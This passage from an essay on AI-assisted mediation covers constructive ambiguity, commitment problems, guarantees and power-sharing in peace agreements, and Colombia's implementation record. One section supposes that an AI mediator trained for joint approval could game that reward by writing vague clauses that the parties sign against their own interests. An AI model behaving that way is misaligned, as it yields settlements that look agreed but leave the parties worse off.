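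Leahy blames the delay mainly on slow reform by the British government and unionists. Other scholars think republicans held on to their weapons to extract concessions, and that the attacks of 11 September 2001 forced them to begin disarming. The wording let each side accuse the other of breaking the agreement while believing it had kept its own promises, though on either account the wording was probably not the main cause of the delay.

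### When ambiguity buys time

A precise clause might not have served Northern Ireland better. Sinn Féin might have refused to sign one that required immediate disarmament, and the Ulster Unionists might have refused one that plainly didn't. Writing when the dispute over weapons was at its worst, the journalist McKittrick (2000) called constructive ambiguity "an immensely valuable ingredient" in the peace process. Mitchell concludes in *Cooking the Fudge* that such ambiguity helped political progress but did little for relations between the two communities.

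The same agreement's ambiguity about national identity was more successful, and Whitten (2020), in *The Belfast ‘Good Friday’ Agreement and Unconstructive Ambiguity*, counts it among the agreement's great triumphs. Unionists could see the agreement as securing their place in the United Kingdom, and republicans could see it as a step towards a united Ireland. Nobody had to act on either view by a particular date. The text was also precise about how to decide the matter, requiring the consent of a majority in Northern Ireland for any change in its status.

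The clause on weapons had a two-year deadline but no comparable rule for who had to move first. Resolution 242 had no deadline, but waiting favoured the side that held the land. Ambiguity seems safest when nobody needs to act on the disputed words soon and neither side gains by stalling. Two business partners with no overseas customers can promise each other "a fair share" of overseas profits without much risk, but they should settle on a percentage before the first big order arrives.

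A vague clause only postpones the argument unless the parties also take steps that give them some reason to trust each other. In May 2000, for example, the IRA agreed to let two foreign statesmen, Cyril Ramaphosa and Martti Ahtisaari, inspect some of its weapons. This was a small step that unionists could check, and power-sharing resumed the same month.

### Why an AI mediator might drift towards vagueness

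Suppose two firms both claim a patent. Winning it is worth 8 to either firm, losing it is worth 2, and sharing it equally is worth 5. Carrying on without a deal is worth 5.5 to each. The firms won't both sign any precise settlement, because one firm's gain is the other's loss, so at least one of them gets 5 or less.

Now suppose the mediator writes that the patent "shall belong to the party with the stronger claim". If each firm thinks it has a 70% chance of being that party, each values the clause at 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2, and both sign. But the two chances add up to 140%, so at least one firm is wrong. If the true odds are even, each firm can expect only 5 before legal fees, and both would have done better without a deal.

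Vague wording can make a draft more likely to be approved even when nobody is overconfident, because each precise term gives somebody a reason to object. If each precise term independently has a 5% chance of getting the draft rejected, a draft with 20 of them is approved 36% of the time, and a draft with five is approved 77% of the time. A developer who rewards a system for joint approval therefore also rewards it for leaving out precise terms.

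It is unclear whether real systems behave this way. No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how vague AI-written consensus statements are or whether training for approval makes them vaguer. The evidence is indirect, and some of it is against the idea. The Habermas Machine's statements were clearer than those of human mediators even though it was trained for endorsement, as *From Divergence to Consensus* (2025) also notes. In the web-domain experiment, most pairs accepted proposals that were more specific than their own deals.

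Neither result is very reassuring about settlements, because the group statements committed nobody to anything and the domain sellers had no deep conflict that the AI could have hidden with vague wording. Some designers explicitly ask for precision. *Generative Social Choice* (2025) instructs the model to give "a single, clear stance" and a very high level of detail when writing a group's statement. The instruction is sensible, but it isn't evidence that the resulting statements were precise. It may also be harder to follow when the group is two enemies rather than people with similar opinions.

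### Who gets to say yes

Syria's delegate also criticized Resolution 242 because the Palestinians, whom he called the party directly concerned, were "totally absent from the picture". Their absence did not prevent a unanimous Council vote.

The problem also arises within a party that takes part in the negotiation. Suppose a union's negotiating committee consists mostly of people close to retirement, and it gives up a pay rise in return for better pensions. The employer and the union have both agreed, but the apprentices are worse off. An AI mediator that interviewed the committee at length would have learned a lot about pensions but might have learned little about what the apprentices wanted.

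In 2016, the Colombian government and the Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC), a rebel group, signed an accord to end more than five decades of war. CIPS's *The Promise of Peace and Justice in Colombia* recounts how 50.2% of voters rejected it in a referendum that October. The two sides renegotiated, and Congress ratified a revised accord in November without a second referendum. The revision required the FARC to declare its assets and hand them over for reparations to victims, and it defined more exactly how a special tribunal would restrict the liberty of those it sentenced. Former commanders could still stand for office.

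The result is good evidence that the negotiators did not speak for the whole country, but weak evidence of what the country needed. If one voter in 400 had switched from no to yes, the accord would have passed with nearly half of voters still against it. A yes-or-no question also could not show which terms people objected to. Changing the text did not end the opposition. Iván Duque, a leader of the "no" campaign, won the presidency in 2018, and Abelardo de la Espriella, who won it in 2026, has threatened to close the tribunal.

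Referendums come after the drafting, and including more people earlier might produce a better text. Two statistical studies, both reviewed in Kane's *Peace Agreement Provisions and the Durability of Peace* (2019), are often cited in support. Nilsson's 2012 study of 83 agreements from 1989 to 2004 found that peace lasted longer when civil society groups, such as churches, unions and charities, took part. Krause and colleagues' 2018 study of 82 agreements since the Cold War found a similar link for agreements that women delegates had signed. Krause and colleagues argue that women's participation leads to more provisions on political reform and better implementation, because women negotiators have ties to women's groups outside the talks.

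That explanation is plausible and fits the idea that people outside the talks know about interests the negotiators miss, but the statistics can't confirm it. Nilsson counts an agreement as inclusive if civil society took part in the talks or if the text gives it a role in implementation, so a drafter can't tell from the result whether to invite these groups to the talks or just write them into the text. Krause and colleagues use signatures as a proxy for participation, although a delegate may sign a text she had little part in writing.

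Both studies are also observational. Governments and rebels who are already serious about peace may be more willing to include other people, in which case inclusion would correlate with lasting peace without causing it. The two samples cover much of the same period and probably share many agreements, so the second result is not fully independent of the first.

Past agreements are also a poor guide to who has been left out. Kane cites a review of 800 peace agreements since 1990, which found that only 18% mentioned women. A model that learns from such texts what a settlement normally contains will learn to leave women out.

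An AI mediator could interview thousands of apprentices or villagers, but giving each group a veto would increase the pressure to use vague wording. If every group has an independent 90% chance of accepting a precise draft, two groups will both accept it 81% of the time, and ten groups will all accept it only 35% of the time. A mediator can avoid some of this pressure by interviewing many people about their interests while requiring only a few parties to sign, although those few can still ignore what the others said.

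## Why parties abandon agreements that once served them

A settlement can fail even when its wording is clear, everyone affected had a say and the terms give each side what it needs. The two firms that shared a warehouse were both content until one found cheaper space. Political scientists similarly explain many broken peace agreements as ones that served both sides at signing but were later no longer worth keeping. This is the main alternative to the explanation that the terms missed somebody's interests, and it is discouraging for mediators because a longer interview would not have fixed the problem.

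### The commitment problem

War is so destructive that two rational enemies should nearly always be able to find a division of the spoils that both prefer to fighting. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* identifies the commitment problem as one reason they sometimes fail to. In such cases, a bargain would suit both sides, but at least one of them cannot credibly promise to keep it.

Suppose a government and a rebel army are fighting over a province worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning, and the fighting will cost each side another 10, so each expects 40 from carrying on. Splitting the province would give each of them 50. But the rebels have to disarm before the split, and the government would then have a 90% chance of winning a new war. Attacking would be worth 80 to the government, more than the 50 it agreed to accept. The rebels could expect nothing from fighting back, since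 their 10% chance of winning would be worth 10 and fighting would cost them 10. The rebels can foresee this, so they continue the current war, from which they expect 40, instead of disarming.

Both sides correctly understand that the even split serves them, but the government has no way to commit itself to keeping it.

Fearon describes three versions of the commitment problem. A declining state may attack a rival before the rival grows stronger, either side may strike first because surprise is an advantage, or the two may be bargaining over something that brings power, such as high ground. Powell (2006) argues that the same basic mechanism underlies all three. He also warns that "commitment problem" can become a catch-all label if it means only that nobody can enforce promises. Almost any broken agreement fits that description afterwards, so a useful explanation has to identify which payoff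 changed and when.

### When keeping the deal pays

A self-enforcing agreement is one that each party does better by keeping than by breaking, at every stage. Suppose keeping it pays a party *c* in each period. Breaking it pays *b* once and then *p* in every later period. The party values each period at a fraction δ of the one before, because it is impatient or doubts that it will be around to benefit. It does at least as well by keeping the agreement if

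*c* / (1 − δ) ≥ *b* + δ*p* / (1 − δ)

The left side adds up all the payoffs from keeping the deal, and the right side does the same for breaking it. Take a government that gets 5 per period from a peace agreement. It could seize 9 by breaking the agreement, but would then get only 3 per period from the renewed conflict. With δ at 0.8, the sums come out as follows:

| Situation | One-time gain from breaking | Later payoff per period | Total from breaking | Total from keeping |
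|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebels still armed | 9 | 3 | 21 | 25 |
| Rebels disarmed | 9 | 4.5 | 27 | 25 |
| Rebels disarmed, outside guarantee | 6 | 4.5 | 24 | 25 |

When the government signs, it intends to keep the agreement, and keeping it is the better choice. Once the rebels disarm, renewed conflict becomes easier for the government. This raises its later payoff from breaking the agreement to 4.5, so breaking it becomes the better choice, even though the terms are as good for the government as before. An outside power that would punish an attack can reduce the one-time gain from breaking to 6, which is enough to save the agreement. If that power withdraws while the rebels are still defenceless, the total payoff from breaking returns to 27.

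Better terms could also preserve the agreement without the guarantee. If the government received 5.5 per period instead of 5, keeping the agreement would be worth 27.5, enough for it to survive disarmament. Impatience makes the agreement harder to sustain. A president who expects to lose office soon, and whose δ is only 0.6, would break the original agreement even with the rebels fully armed, because breaking it would be worth 13.5 and keeping it 12.5.

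The condition has to hold for both the rebels and the government. A mediator that checks it only at signing will approve agreements that fail a year later.

Courts solve much of the commitment problem in commercial disputes. A firm that breaks a warehouse contract may have to pay damages, which reduces its gain from leaving. The problem is worst where no court can enforce the agreement, as between a government and an armed group, although a tenant who can't afford a lawyer may be in much the same position.

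### Disarmament after civil wars

In *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, Walter (1997) explains why only 20% of civil wars between 1940 and 1990 ended through negotiation, compared with 55% of wars between states. Egypt and Israel could each keep an army on its own side of a buffer zone, so if one had cheated, the other would have been in roughly the same position as before the agreement. But a government and its rebels usually have to merge into one state with one army, so a group that complies with the treaty gives up the means of enforcing it.

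A cautious timetable doesn't solve this. Even if disarmament comes late and in matching steps, a group eventually becomes unable to defend itself, and its enemy can wait until then to attack. Walter adds that a plan with a 95% chance of proceeding safely may look acceptable on paper, but even a slight risk of attack is often too much for those who have to disarm. New courts and police forces do little to reassure people at first, because former enemies staff them.

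An outside power can help if its promise is believable. For that, Walter argues, it must have its own reasons for caring about the outcome, enough force to punish whoever cheats, and a way to show resolve, such as stationing soldiers where an attack would hit them.

Walter tested the theory by comparing 41 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990. A settlement counted as successful if the combatants had drafted it together, it left the opposition intact and it stopped the war for at least five years. A guarantee could be anything from a public promise of intervention to a force of 10,000 or more.

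| | Lasting settlement | Victory for one side |
|---|---|---|
| Talks, with an outside guarantee | 6 | 0 |
| Talks, without a guarantee | 2 | 9 |
| No serious talks | 0 | 24 |

All six wars with guarantees ended in settlement, and the fairer comparison is with the eleven other wars that had serious talks, of which two ended in settlement. The usual summary, that 33 of the 35 other wars ended in victory, overstates the contrast because 24 of those 35 never had serious talks. In seven of the nine wars where talks failed, the parties had signed a peace treaty. A system judged by signatures would have counted those seven as successes, but every treaty broke down within a year.

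The two settlements that lasted without a guarantee were in Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970. Walter points out that neither war involved organised partisan armies that had to disband, so nobody had to pass through the dangerous period. This fits the theory, but one can usually find something that sets two exceptions apart. Ethnic divisions, the presence of a mediator and how easily the country could be divided had little connection with success. Among wars with talks, the only other factor that helped predict a lasting settlement was a military stalemate.

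The perfect record of guarantees depends partly on how Walter classified the cases. Chad's accord of August 1979 promised a neutral African force, which did not arrive on schedule, and Walter counts this as a war without a guarantee. Walter counted large foreign armies as guarantees if they brought peace, which partly defines the cause by its effect. Walter also treats the 1976 agreement in Lebanon as a success, although historians usually date the Lebanese civil war from 1975 to 1990. If both were counted as guaranteed settlements that failed, guarantees would have worked in five cases out of seven, and talks without them in two out of ten. The gap would still be large, but it would no longer be true that guarantees always worked.

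Walter (2002) argues in *Committing to Peace* that groups that get guarantees for demobilisation and a share in the first post-war government will carry out their settlement, and that groups that don't will eventually go back to war. *Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America* questions whether guarantees backed by force are necessary. Nicaragua, one of Walter's six successes, is a borderline case because its outside force consisted of 260 unarmed UN peacekeepers and 800 Venezuelan paratroopers, and the settlement let the Contra rebels police a fifth of the country.

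Walter concluded that unarmed observers do little good, but later evidence is more favorable. Kane describes a 2010 study by Mattes and Savun of 51 civil war agreements, in which war was less likely to return when the parties had to report on their own forces and outsiders could check. Kane also lists six studies published after Walter's that link outside guarantees to longer peace. The same few researchers wrote most of them, partly using the same data, so they provide fewer than six independent confirmations.

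### Ceasefires made under pressure

States face a milder version of the problem because they keep their armies. Kane reports that Virginia Page Fortna studied how long 48 ceasefires lasted in interstate wars that ended between 1946 and 1997. She controlled for factors including how decisive the victory was, how great the losses were and how strong each side was. Each of three measures was associated with longer peace: explicit outside guarantees, international monitors or troops, and buffer zones. Limits on weapons and the withdrawal of forces from the ceasefire line were not. Agreements with more of these protections also tended to last longer.

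Most of the measures that helped would reduce the gain from a surprise attack. Some also prevent a stray patrol or misread troop movement from restarting a war neither side wants, a danger the formula above leaves out.

Werner and Yuen (2005), in *Making and Keeping Peace*, accept that enforcement measures can help but doubt that they are enough once one side believes another war would win it better terms. They find that "unnatural" ceasefires, those brought about by outside pressure, were significantly more likely to fail. Ceasefires after wars with consistent battle outcomes were more likely to last, presumably because both sides had a clearer idea of what more fighting would bring. They argue that getting the terms right may matter more than the means of enforcing them.

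This is weaker support than it seems for the view that agreements fail because they miss the parties' interests. The "right" terms here are the ones that match what each side could expect from fighting. They may give a strong army a valley it hardly needs and leave the farmers who live there with nothing.

Beardsley (2008), in *Agreement without peace*, finds a similar pattern in international crises from 1918 to 2001. Mediation helps parties reach agreement in the short run, but the agreement can be less durable. A mediator may add rewards or threats, which fade as its attention moves elsewhere. Suppose an agreement is worth only 4 per period to the government in the first row of the table, so that keeping it is worth 20 and breaking it 21. A mediator who adds aid worth 1 per period raises the value of keeping it to 25, and the government signs. If the aid stops after three years, keeping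 the agreement is again worth 20, and the government gains more by breaking it. Beardsley, in *The mediation dilemma*, describes the result as parties formally agreeing to concessions that they cannot support in the long term.

The clearest example in *Using the Right Tool for the Job* (Beardsley, 2013) is Rwanda. Outsiders pressed hard for the Arusha Accords of 1993 and promised a peacekeeping force, but the force arrived slowly and was weaker than expected, and the accords went largely unimplemented. Hutu extremists whom the negotiators had deliberately left out then gained the upper hand and carried out the genocide of 1994. The civil war before the accords had been much less dangerous to civilians.

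Beardsley advises mediators to save heavy pressure for stopping massive bloodshed, and to follow it with peacekeepers and reforms that give the parties their own reasons to keep the peace. The American envoy Richard Holbrooke brokered the Dayton Accords while NATO was bombing Serbian positions. The accords stopped the killing in Bosnia, though Beardsley still thought the peace precarious in 2013. In the Indonesian province of Aceh, Martti Ahtisaari mediated without any means of changing either side's incentives. He helped write an agreement that turned the rebels into a political party, though the tsunami of 2004 and the army's recent gains had already pushed both sides towards peace.

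An AI mediator has no aid or soldiers to offer, so on its own it would be more like Ahtisaari than Holbrooke. It is unlikely to create artificial incentives unless a government uses it to apply them, but it also can't guarantee anything.

The type of pressure also seems to matter. Pechenkina (2019), in *Third-Party Pressure for Peace*, examined ceasefires from 1914 to 2001 and found that diplomatic pressure was associated with breakdown, military pressure was associated with longer peace, and economic pressure made no difference in the long run. She argues that all pressure leaves somebody unhappy with the terms, but only the most crippling kinds make another war too expensive. On this view, an agreement can last for decades even though one side never liked it.

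### Easy cases and hard cases

None of these researchers could assign guarantees or mediators at random. If outside powers guarantee only the agreements that look likely to succeed, guarantees will appear more useful than they are. Mediation will appear less useful than it is if mediators take on the worst conflicts.

Walter offers two checks against the first possibility. The link between guarantees and success remained when she looked only at the 17 wars with talks, and the records of those talks are full of arguments about security. Parties who were going to make peace anyway would not have argued so much about who would protect them. This is fairly convincing evidence that the parties wanted guarantees, but weaker evidence of why outsiders gave them. Britain and Canada declined to join a peacekeeping force for Uganda's accord of December 1985, and the accord collapsed. Their absence may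 have caused the collapse, or they may have stayed away because they foresaw it. Dwyer's *Window for Peace* (2017) noted that nobody had yet systematically studied how such guarantees come about.

Most of the evidence suggests that strong agreements and peacekeeping are used where peace is hard to keep. *Peace Time* (Fortna 2004) finds that states usually put more into a ceasefire agreement in such cases, so a simple comparison of strong and weak agreements would understate the benefit of strong ones. Fortna's *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace* examines where peacekeepers tend to go after civil wars, adjusts for this, and finds that they make peace more stable. Pechenkina compared similar ceasefires with and without pressure, and her results held. These adjustments can account only for differences that have been measured, which leaves out information such as a diplomat's private suspicion that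 a general is lying.

Beardsley's result is harder to attribute to difficult cases, because those should also produce fewer agreements in the short run. But another kind of selection could explain it. Suppose that 30 of 100 conflicts would end in agreement without a mediator, and 24 of those agreements would last. With a mediator, 60 end in agreement and 36 last. The share that lasts drops from 80% to 60%, even though the mediator has added 12 lasting agreements and undermined none. The additional agreements are more fragile because they come from conflicts that could not have been settled without a mediator. Whether the mediator does more good than harm depends on what happens when the other 24 agreements collapse, and Rwanda is a reason not to assume that a failed agreement leaves people no worse off.

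### Telling the two explanations apart

In the earlier example of ten units to divide, the AI mediator left out the guards because the armed group had not mentioned protection. If the group signed and the government then attacked, both explanations would fit, because the settlement overlooked the group's interest in protection and gave the government no reason to keep its word.

Security is often a party's most important interest. Robert Mugabe, then a leader of the rebels fighting white rule in Rhodesia, said in 1977 that he would rather control the army and let Ian Smith, the white prime minister, have all of Parliament than the reverse. The rebels publicly demanded majority rule, but they signed the 1979 agreement that created Zimbabwe only after Britain agreed to send about 1,200 Commonwealth troops and keep them there until a new government was in place.

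Some observations would still favour one explanation over the other:

| What to look for | The terms missed an interest | Keeping the terms stopped paying |
|---|---|---|
| What the unhappy party asks for | Different terms | The same terms with more protection |
| Who breaks the agreement | The party whose need it left out, even if that party is weak | The party that has grown stronger, or one that fears an attack |
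| When it breaks | Whenever the omission begins to hurt | Around a shift in power, such as disarmament or a guarantor's departure |
| What a guarantee does if the terms stay the same | Resentment continues, even if nobody fights | Both sides carry out the terms willingly |

Much of Walter's evidence belongs in the right-hand column. In many of the wars, negotiators settled the political and economic questions first and then got stuck on security. In Laos and Vietnam, fighting resumed soon after foreign forces withdrew. The ambiguity over the IRA's weapons is harder to place because each side wanted the other to move first, and they also disagreed about what the text required.

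The last row is the hardest to use. A large foreign army can keep the peace between people who hate the terms, so peace while the army is there is little evidence that they accept them. The parties' statements are informative, but they have reasons to disguise their motives. A group that wants to restart the war can claim to be frightened, and Yuen, in a study of peacekeeping after civil wars, warns that it is difficult to tell insincere parties from merely distrustful ones. Their consent to peacekeepers helps to show whether a ceasefire is precarious, she finds, but it doesn't show why.

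In some conflicts, an agreement leaves out an armed group and is also weakly enforced. PeaceRep, a peace research programme, describes how Israel continued air strikes in Lebanon after the Israeli and Lebanese governments had agreed to extend a ceasefire. Israel argued that the strikes were no violation because Hezbollah, the armed group it was attacking, was not a party. Hezbollah has repeatedly refused to disarm, and outside enforcement is weak. Signing would make Hezbollah a party to the agreement but would neither ensure that it disarmed nor strengthen outside enforcement.

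A mediator can privately ask each party whether it would want these terms if it were certain the other side would keep them. If a party says no, it needs different terms. If it says yes but still won't sign, it probably needs a guarantee, or a timetable that never leaves it defenceless, and rewriting the rest of the agreement will not help.

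## What data on peace agreements show about implementation and durability

Asking each party in private may reveal what is wrong with a draft, but we can only learn whether the parties carry it out after they sign. Most commercial settlements are confidential, so the best public evidence comes from peace agreements. Researchers have coded the texts of hundreds of them and followed a few dozen for years. A developer would probably use the same material to train or check an AI mediator, and CSIS has already used it to draft settlements for Ukraine.

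### How researchers turn an accord into data

The earliest studies, including Walter's, counted agreements and compared them with other ways of ending a war. They did not record in detail what the agreements contained. Later researchers coded the provisions, the types of commitment in each text, and then began to check whether anyone had kept them. Three datasets are now in wide use:

| Dataset | What it covers | What researchers record | A question it can answer |
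|---|---|---|---|
| UCDP Peace Agreement Dataset (Uppsala University) | More than 200 agreements since 1975, mostly from civil wars | Whether the text contains each of about 30 types of provision | Do agreements that promise disarmament last longer? |
| PA-X (University of Edinburgh) | Documents from all stages of peace processes since 1990, including ceasefires and partial deals | How the text deals with more than 225 topics | How often do agreements mention women? |
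| Peace Accords Matrix (University of Notre Dame) | 34 comprehensive agreements since 1989 | How far the parties had carried out each of 51 types of provision, year by year | Do governments keep their promises to reform the police? |

The first two datasets describe only what the parties wrote, so a promise of land reform gets the same entry whether the government later hands over all the promised land or none of it. The Peace Accords Matrix covers far fewer agreements but tracks how each is implemented for up to ten years (Joshi, Quinn and Regan, 2015, *Annualized implementation data on comprehensive intrastate peace accords, 1989–2012*).

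Using Uppsala data, Kane reports that 58% of 216 peace agreements signed between 1975 and 2011 ended the violence for at least five years. If the risk of collapse were constant, it would be about 10% a year.

That figure depends on what counts as one agreement. Suppose a government and a rebel group sign three partial deals that break down, then a fourth that holds. Counting each deal separately gives a success rate of one in four, even though the war is over. This choice matters because the 34 accords in the Peace Accords Matrix incorporate more than 100 partial agreements. Enemies who reach a comprehensive accord have already agreed on a great deal, so findings about these 34 may not apply to a hurried ceasefire.

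The Matrix scores each provision from 0 to 3, where 0 means that nothing has happened, 1 is minimal progress, 2 is intermediate and 3 is full implementation. Researchers can then add up the scores and express them as a share of the maximum. Here are two invented agreements with four provisions each:

| Provision | Agreement A | Agreement B |
|---|---|---|
| Rebels disarm | 3 | 2 |
| Government frees prisoners | 3 | 2 |
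| Government protects former fighters | 0 | 1 |
| Government distributes land | 0 | 1 |
| Share of the maximum | 50% | 50% |

Agreements A and B have the same overall score. Under A, the rebels have given up their weapons and received neither land nor protection. Under B, every commitment is behind schedule, but each side still has something to lose and can still hope to gain. Most people would much prefer the rebels' position under B.

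### Does implementation make peace last?

*Implementing the Peace* (Joshi and Quinn 2015), the main study of this question, finds that how fully the parties implement a comprehensive agreement has a significant long-term effect on how long peace lasts. This applies both to peace between the signatories and to peace between the government and groups that never signed. Joshi and Quinn argue that implementation has this effect because it gets former enemies used to dealing with each other, solves commitment problems and removes some of the original causes of the war.

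Researchers usually study how long peace lasts with survival analysis, a method that medical statisticians use to study how long patients live. A common version is

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × exp(β × *I*(*t*))

Here *h*(*t*) is the risk that war returns at time *t*, given that it hasn't already, and *h*₀(*t*) is that risk with no implementation. *I*(*t*) is the share of the agreement the parties have carried out so far. If β is negative, more implementation is associated with lower risk. The method can use agreements that are still holding when the data end, which a simple average of peace durations would have to leave out or count only up to that date.

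Small changes in annual risk add up. An agreement with a 10% risk of failing each year has a 59% chance of surviving five years. If better implementation cut the risk to 5%, the chance would be 77%. These numbers are hypothetical. A "significant" result means only that chance alone would be unlikely to produce the pattern, so the real effect could be smaller than the one in this example.

This pattern could arise in several ways even if implementation did nothing to protect peace. The simplest is that agreements that last longer have more time to be implemented. If every government carried out a tenth of its promises each year, and half of all agreements collapsed after three years for unrelated reasons, the failed agreements would end with 30% of their promises kept, while the survivors would reach 100% after ten years. Comparing those final scores would wrongly suggest that implementation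 protects peace. The annual scores in the Matrix allow a fairer comparison between agreements of the same age.

Even among agreements of the same age, causation can run from peace to implementation. Officials can't survey farmland or open a police academy in a district where people are shooting at them. A government that plans a spring offensive may stop paying former fighters the autumn before. The agreement's implementation score would then fall before the war resumed, although the decision to fight came first.

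A third factor may also cause both implementation and durability. A rich, well-organised state can keep its promises and deter a new rebellion. Leaders who really want peace tend to do more of what they promised and put up with more provocation.

Goodwill between the signatories would explain why they don't fight each other, but it doesn't so easily explain why the government also fights less with groups that never signed. Joshi and colleagues found the same pattern when they combined eight provisions into a measure of security reform: carrying out these reforms was associated with less conflict with both signatories and other groups. This fits the idea that reform itself helps reduce conflict, though a capable state could explain both the reforms and the lower conflict.

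Kane describes a study by Matanock that seems to conflict with Joshi and colleagues' findings. It found longer peace where agreements included programmes to disarm, demobilise and reintegrate fighters, but no effect from provisions on wider security reform. The two findings may well be compatible, since it is easy to promise to reform an army, and Matanock looked at what the parties promised while Joshi and colleagues looked at what they did.

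Implementation probably helps peace last. Some of the mechanisms are hard to doubt, since a disbanded army cannot quickly return to war. But the statistical link does not measure how many years of peace a government would gain by keeping one more promise.

### Sharing power

Peace agreements often give former enemies a share of power, and researchers have spent two decades studying whether this works. In this research, power-sharing can be political (cabinet posts or seats in parliament), territorial (autonomy for a region), military (a merged army) or economic (a division of state revenue).

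Kane reviews the debate over power-sharing and lasting peace. In a 2003 study of 38 civil war settlements from 1945 to 1998, Hartzell and Hoddie found that peace lasted longer when an agreement shared more of four types of power (political, territorial, military and economic). In 2005 they looked at each type separately and found that territorial and military power-sharing were associated with longer peace. They found no such evidence for political or economic power-sharing. The political result surprised them because political power-sharing is the type most people have in mind.

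Jarstad and Nilsson then examined whether the parties to 83 agreements signed after 1989 had kept these promises. They also found that military and territorial power-sharing mattered and that political power-sharing did not. One plausible reason is that political power-sharing is easier to reverse. A president can appoint a rebel leader to the cabinet and dismiss him days later, whereas it is much harder to undo a merged army.

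Findings like these may depend on how researchers record what happened after an agreement was signed. Jarstad and Nilsson gave each agreement a single assessment. Ottmann and Vüllers later built a dataset that records individual power-sharing events over time for 79 agreements from 1989 to 2006.

How researchers record implementation could matter a lot in a case like Northern Ireland, where power-sharing started late, soon stopped and then resumed. A researcher who must enter "yes" or "no" has to decide whether that counts as implementation. A log of events can include every start and stop, but somebody still has to decide how many months of shared government are enough to count.

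"Political power-sharing" may also be too broad a label. According to Kane, Mukherjee found no effect from sharing executive posts or from proportional appointments to the civil service. Martin also found no effect from executive power-sharing or minority vetoes, but did find an effect from legislative arrangements, such as reserved seats, in some statistical models. Because other models did not show that effect, it is usually best to wait for more data before relying on it.

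These studies do not show that agreements should leave out cabinet posts, because the datasets contain only agreements that the parties signed. If a rebel leader would not sign without the offer of a ministry, the offer's main benefit is the agreement itself, and a comparison among signed agreements cannot detect that benefit. Failing to find an effect in a sample of a few dozen agreements is also weak evidence that no effect exists.

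### Colombia's 578 promises

Colombia's final peace accord with the FARC is the best case for studying how a promise succeeds or stalls, which statistics on 34 accords can't show. The two sides signed it on 24 November 2016, after voters had narrowly rejected an earlier text. It is more comprehensive than any other peace agreement since 1989, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Kroc Institute identifies Colombia's next steps in fourth peace implementation report*.

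The accord gives that university's Kroc Institute, which runs the Peace Accords Matrix, the main responsibility for monitoring it. The institute divides the text into 578 stipulations, or single concrete commitments, and scores each one every month from 0 to 3. Each stipulation must be distinct from the others, and outsiders must be able to observe and measure progress on it without relying too much on officials' word. Deciding what counts as a stipulation takes some judgement, and Peace Insight's *Understanding the implementation of the Colombian peace agreement* gives an earlier count of 588.

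What earns a score depends on the kind of promise. These are some of the institute's own examples:

| Promise | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a director for a unit that searches for missing people | The director took the post in September 2017 | 3 |
| Set up the unit | By September 2018 it had staff, a budget, offices and open cases | 3 |
| Temporarily stop prosecuting small farmers who grow illicit crops | A bill reached Congress in 2019, but its sponsors withdrew it in 2021 | 1, then 0 |
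| Distribute three million hectares of land within 12 years | 243,888 hectares distributed when the researchers described the case | 1 |

The overall completion rate weights each of these equally, so appointing one official counts as much as redistributing an area of land about the size of Belgium.

By November 2019, the parties had completed 25% of the stipulations and were on course to complete another 15%. They had made minimal progress on 36% and had not started on 24%. The Kroc Institute's tenth report, published in May 2026, covers the year to November 2025 (ThinkND, *Launch of the Kroc Institute’s Tenth Report on Colombian Peace Accord Implementation*, 2026). By then, the parties had completed 36% of the stipulations (Council on Foreign Relations, *Colombia’s Peace Deal Is Under Strain. Why Is Violence Rising?*).

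So in six years, Colombia completed about 64 more stipulations, or roughly 11 a year. On the accord's tenth anniversary, UN Secretary-General António Guterres noted that the plan for carrying it out has about five years left (Global Issues, *Colombia*, 2026). At the same pace, a little under half of the stipulations would be complete when the plan ends.

About 80% of the stipulations completed in the first year involved setting up monitoring, making appointments, forming commissions, passing laws or following procedures, which a government can mostly do by signing documents. Starting with these steps is reasonable, since a search unit, for example, needs a director before it can search, but it makes first-year progress a poor guide to how much will be implemented by the tenth year.

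The same split appears across the accord's subjects. Colombia has done best on the ceasefire, verification, constitutional reform and demobilisation. It has done worst on decentralisation, and poorly on reparations, human rights, the rights of women and minorities, and economic development. The University of Notre Dame's comparison with other countries likewise finds that social reforms take longer than security programmes. This is partly because work such as building irrigation inherently takes longer than collecting weapons.

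### Land and the ethnic chapter

The promises furthest behind include those to the countryside and to Indigenous and Afro-Colombian communities. Most of the figures below come from a June report by the United Nations (2026). The figure for ethnic commitments, which also uses the Kroc Institute's measure, comes from Foreign Policy In Focus' *Advancing from Partial Peace in Colombia* and dates from Gustavo Petro's presidency (2022–2026).

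| Commitment | Progress |
|---|---|
| All 578 stipulations | 36% complete |
| Stipulations in the ethnic chapter | 13% complete |
| Land handed over, out of 3 million hectares | 12% |
| Land handed over with a definitive title | 4% |
| Existing holdings given legal recognition, out of 7 million hectares | 58% |
| Rural plans for internet access, cooperatives and electricity | Above 79% |
| Rural plans for technical help, mass land titling and irrigation | 19% on average |

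The ethnic figure is older than the overall one, but that can't explain the gap, because the accord as a whole had already reached 25% in 2019. In September 2024, Kroc Institute researchers acknowledged that the ethnic commitments had not progressed as far as they should have, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Kroc Institute releases third report on Colombian Peace Agreement implementation*.

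The land figures suggest that governments find it easier to recognise what people already have than to give them something new. Recognising a family's existing plot takes nothing from anyone if nobody else claims it. Providing a new plot requires the state to buy or seize land, and somebody has to protect the family that moves in. The two titling figures in the table are hard to reconcile. The country is more than halfway to its target in hectares, but its plan for mass titling is among the three that average 19%, so official numbers could support either a favourable or a critical account of progress.

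Forecasts also vary widely. MercoPress' *Colombia's peace deal turns ten with 36% of its commitments fulfilled* (2026) cites an estimate by the Comptroller's Office, Colombia's public auditor, that distributing the three million hectares would take about 400 years at the current pace. The UN's figures imply a shorter time. By June 2026, the government had handed over almost 370,000 hectares in nine and a half years, and at that average rate the rest would take nearly 70 years. If only land with a definitive title is counted, it would take about 240 years.

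The recent pace was much faster. The UN Verification Mission in Colombia (2026) put the total at 323,579 hectares in mid-March, so the government handed over about 46,000 in the following three months. At that rate, the rest would take about 14 years. The pace may not last, because those were among the last months of Petro's government. President Abelardo de la Espriella took office in August and is moving policy away from redistribution, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

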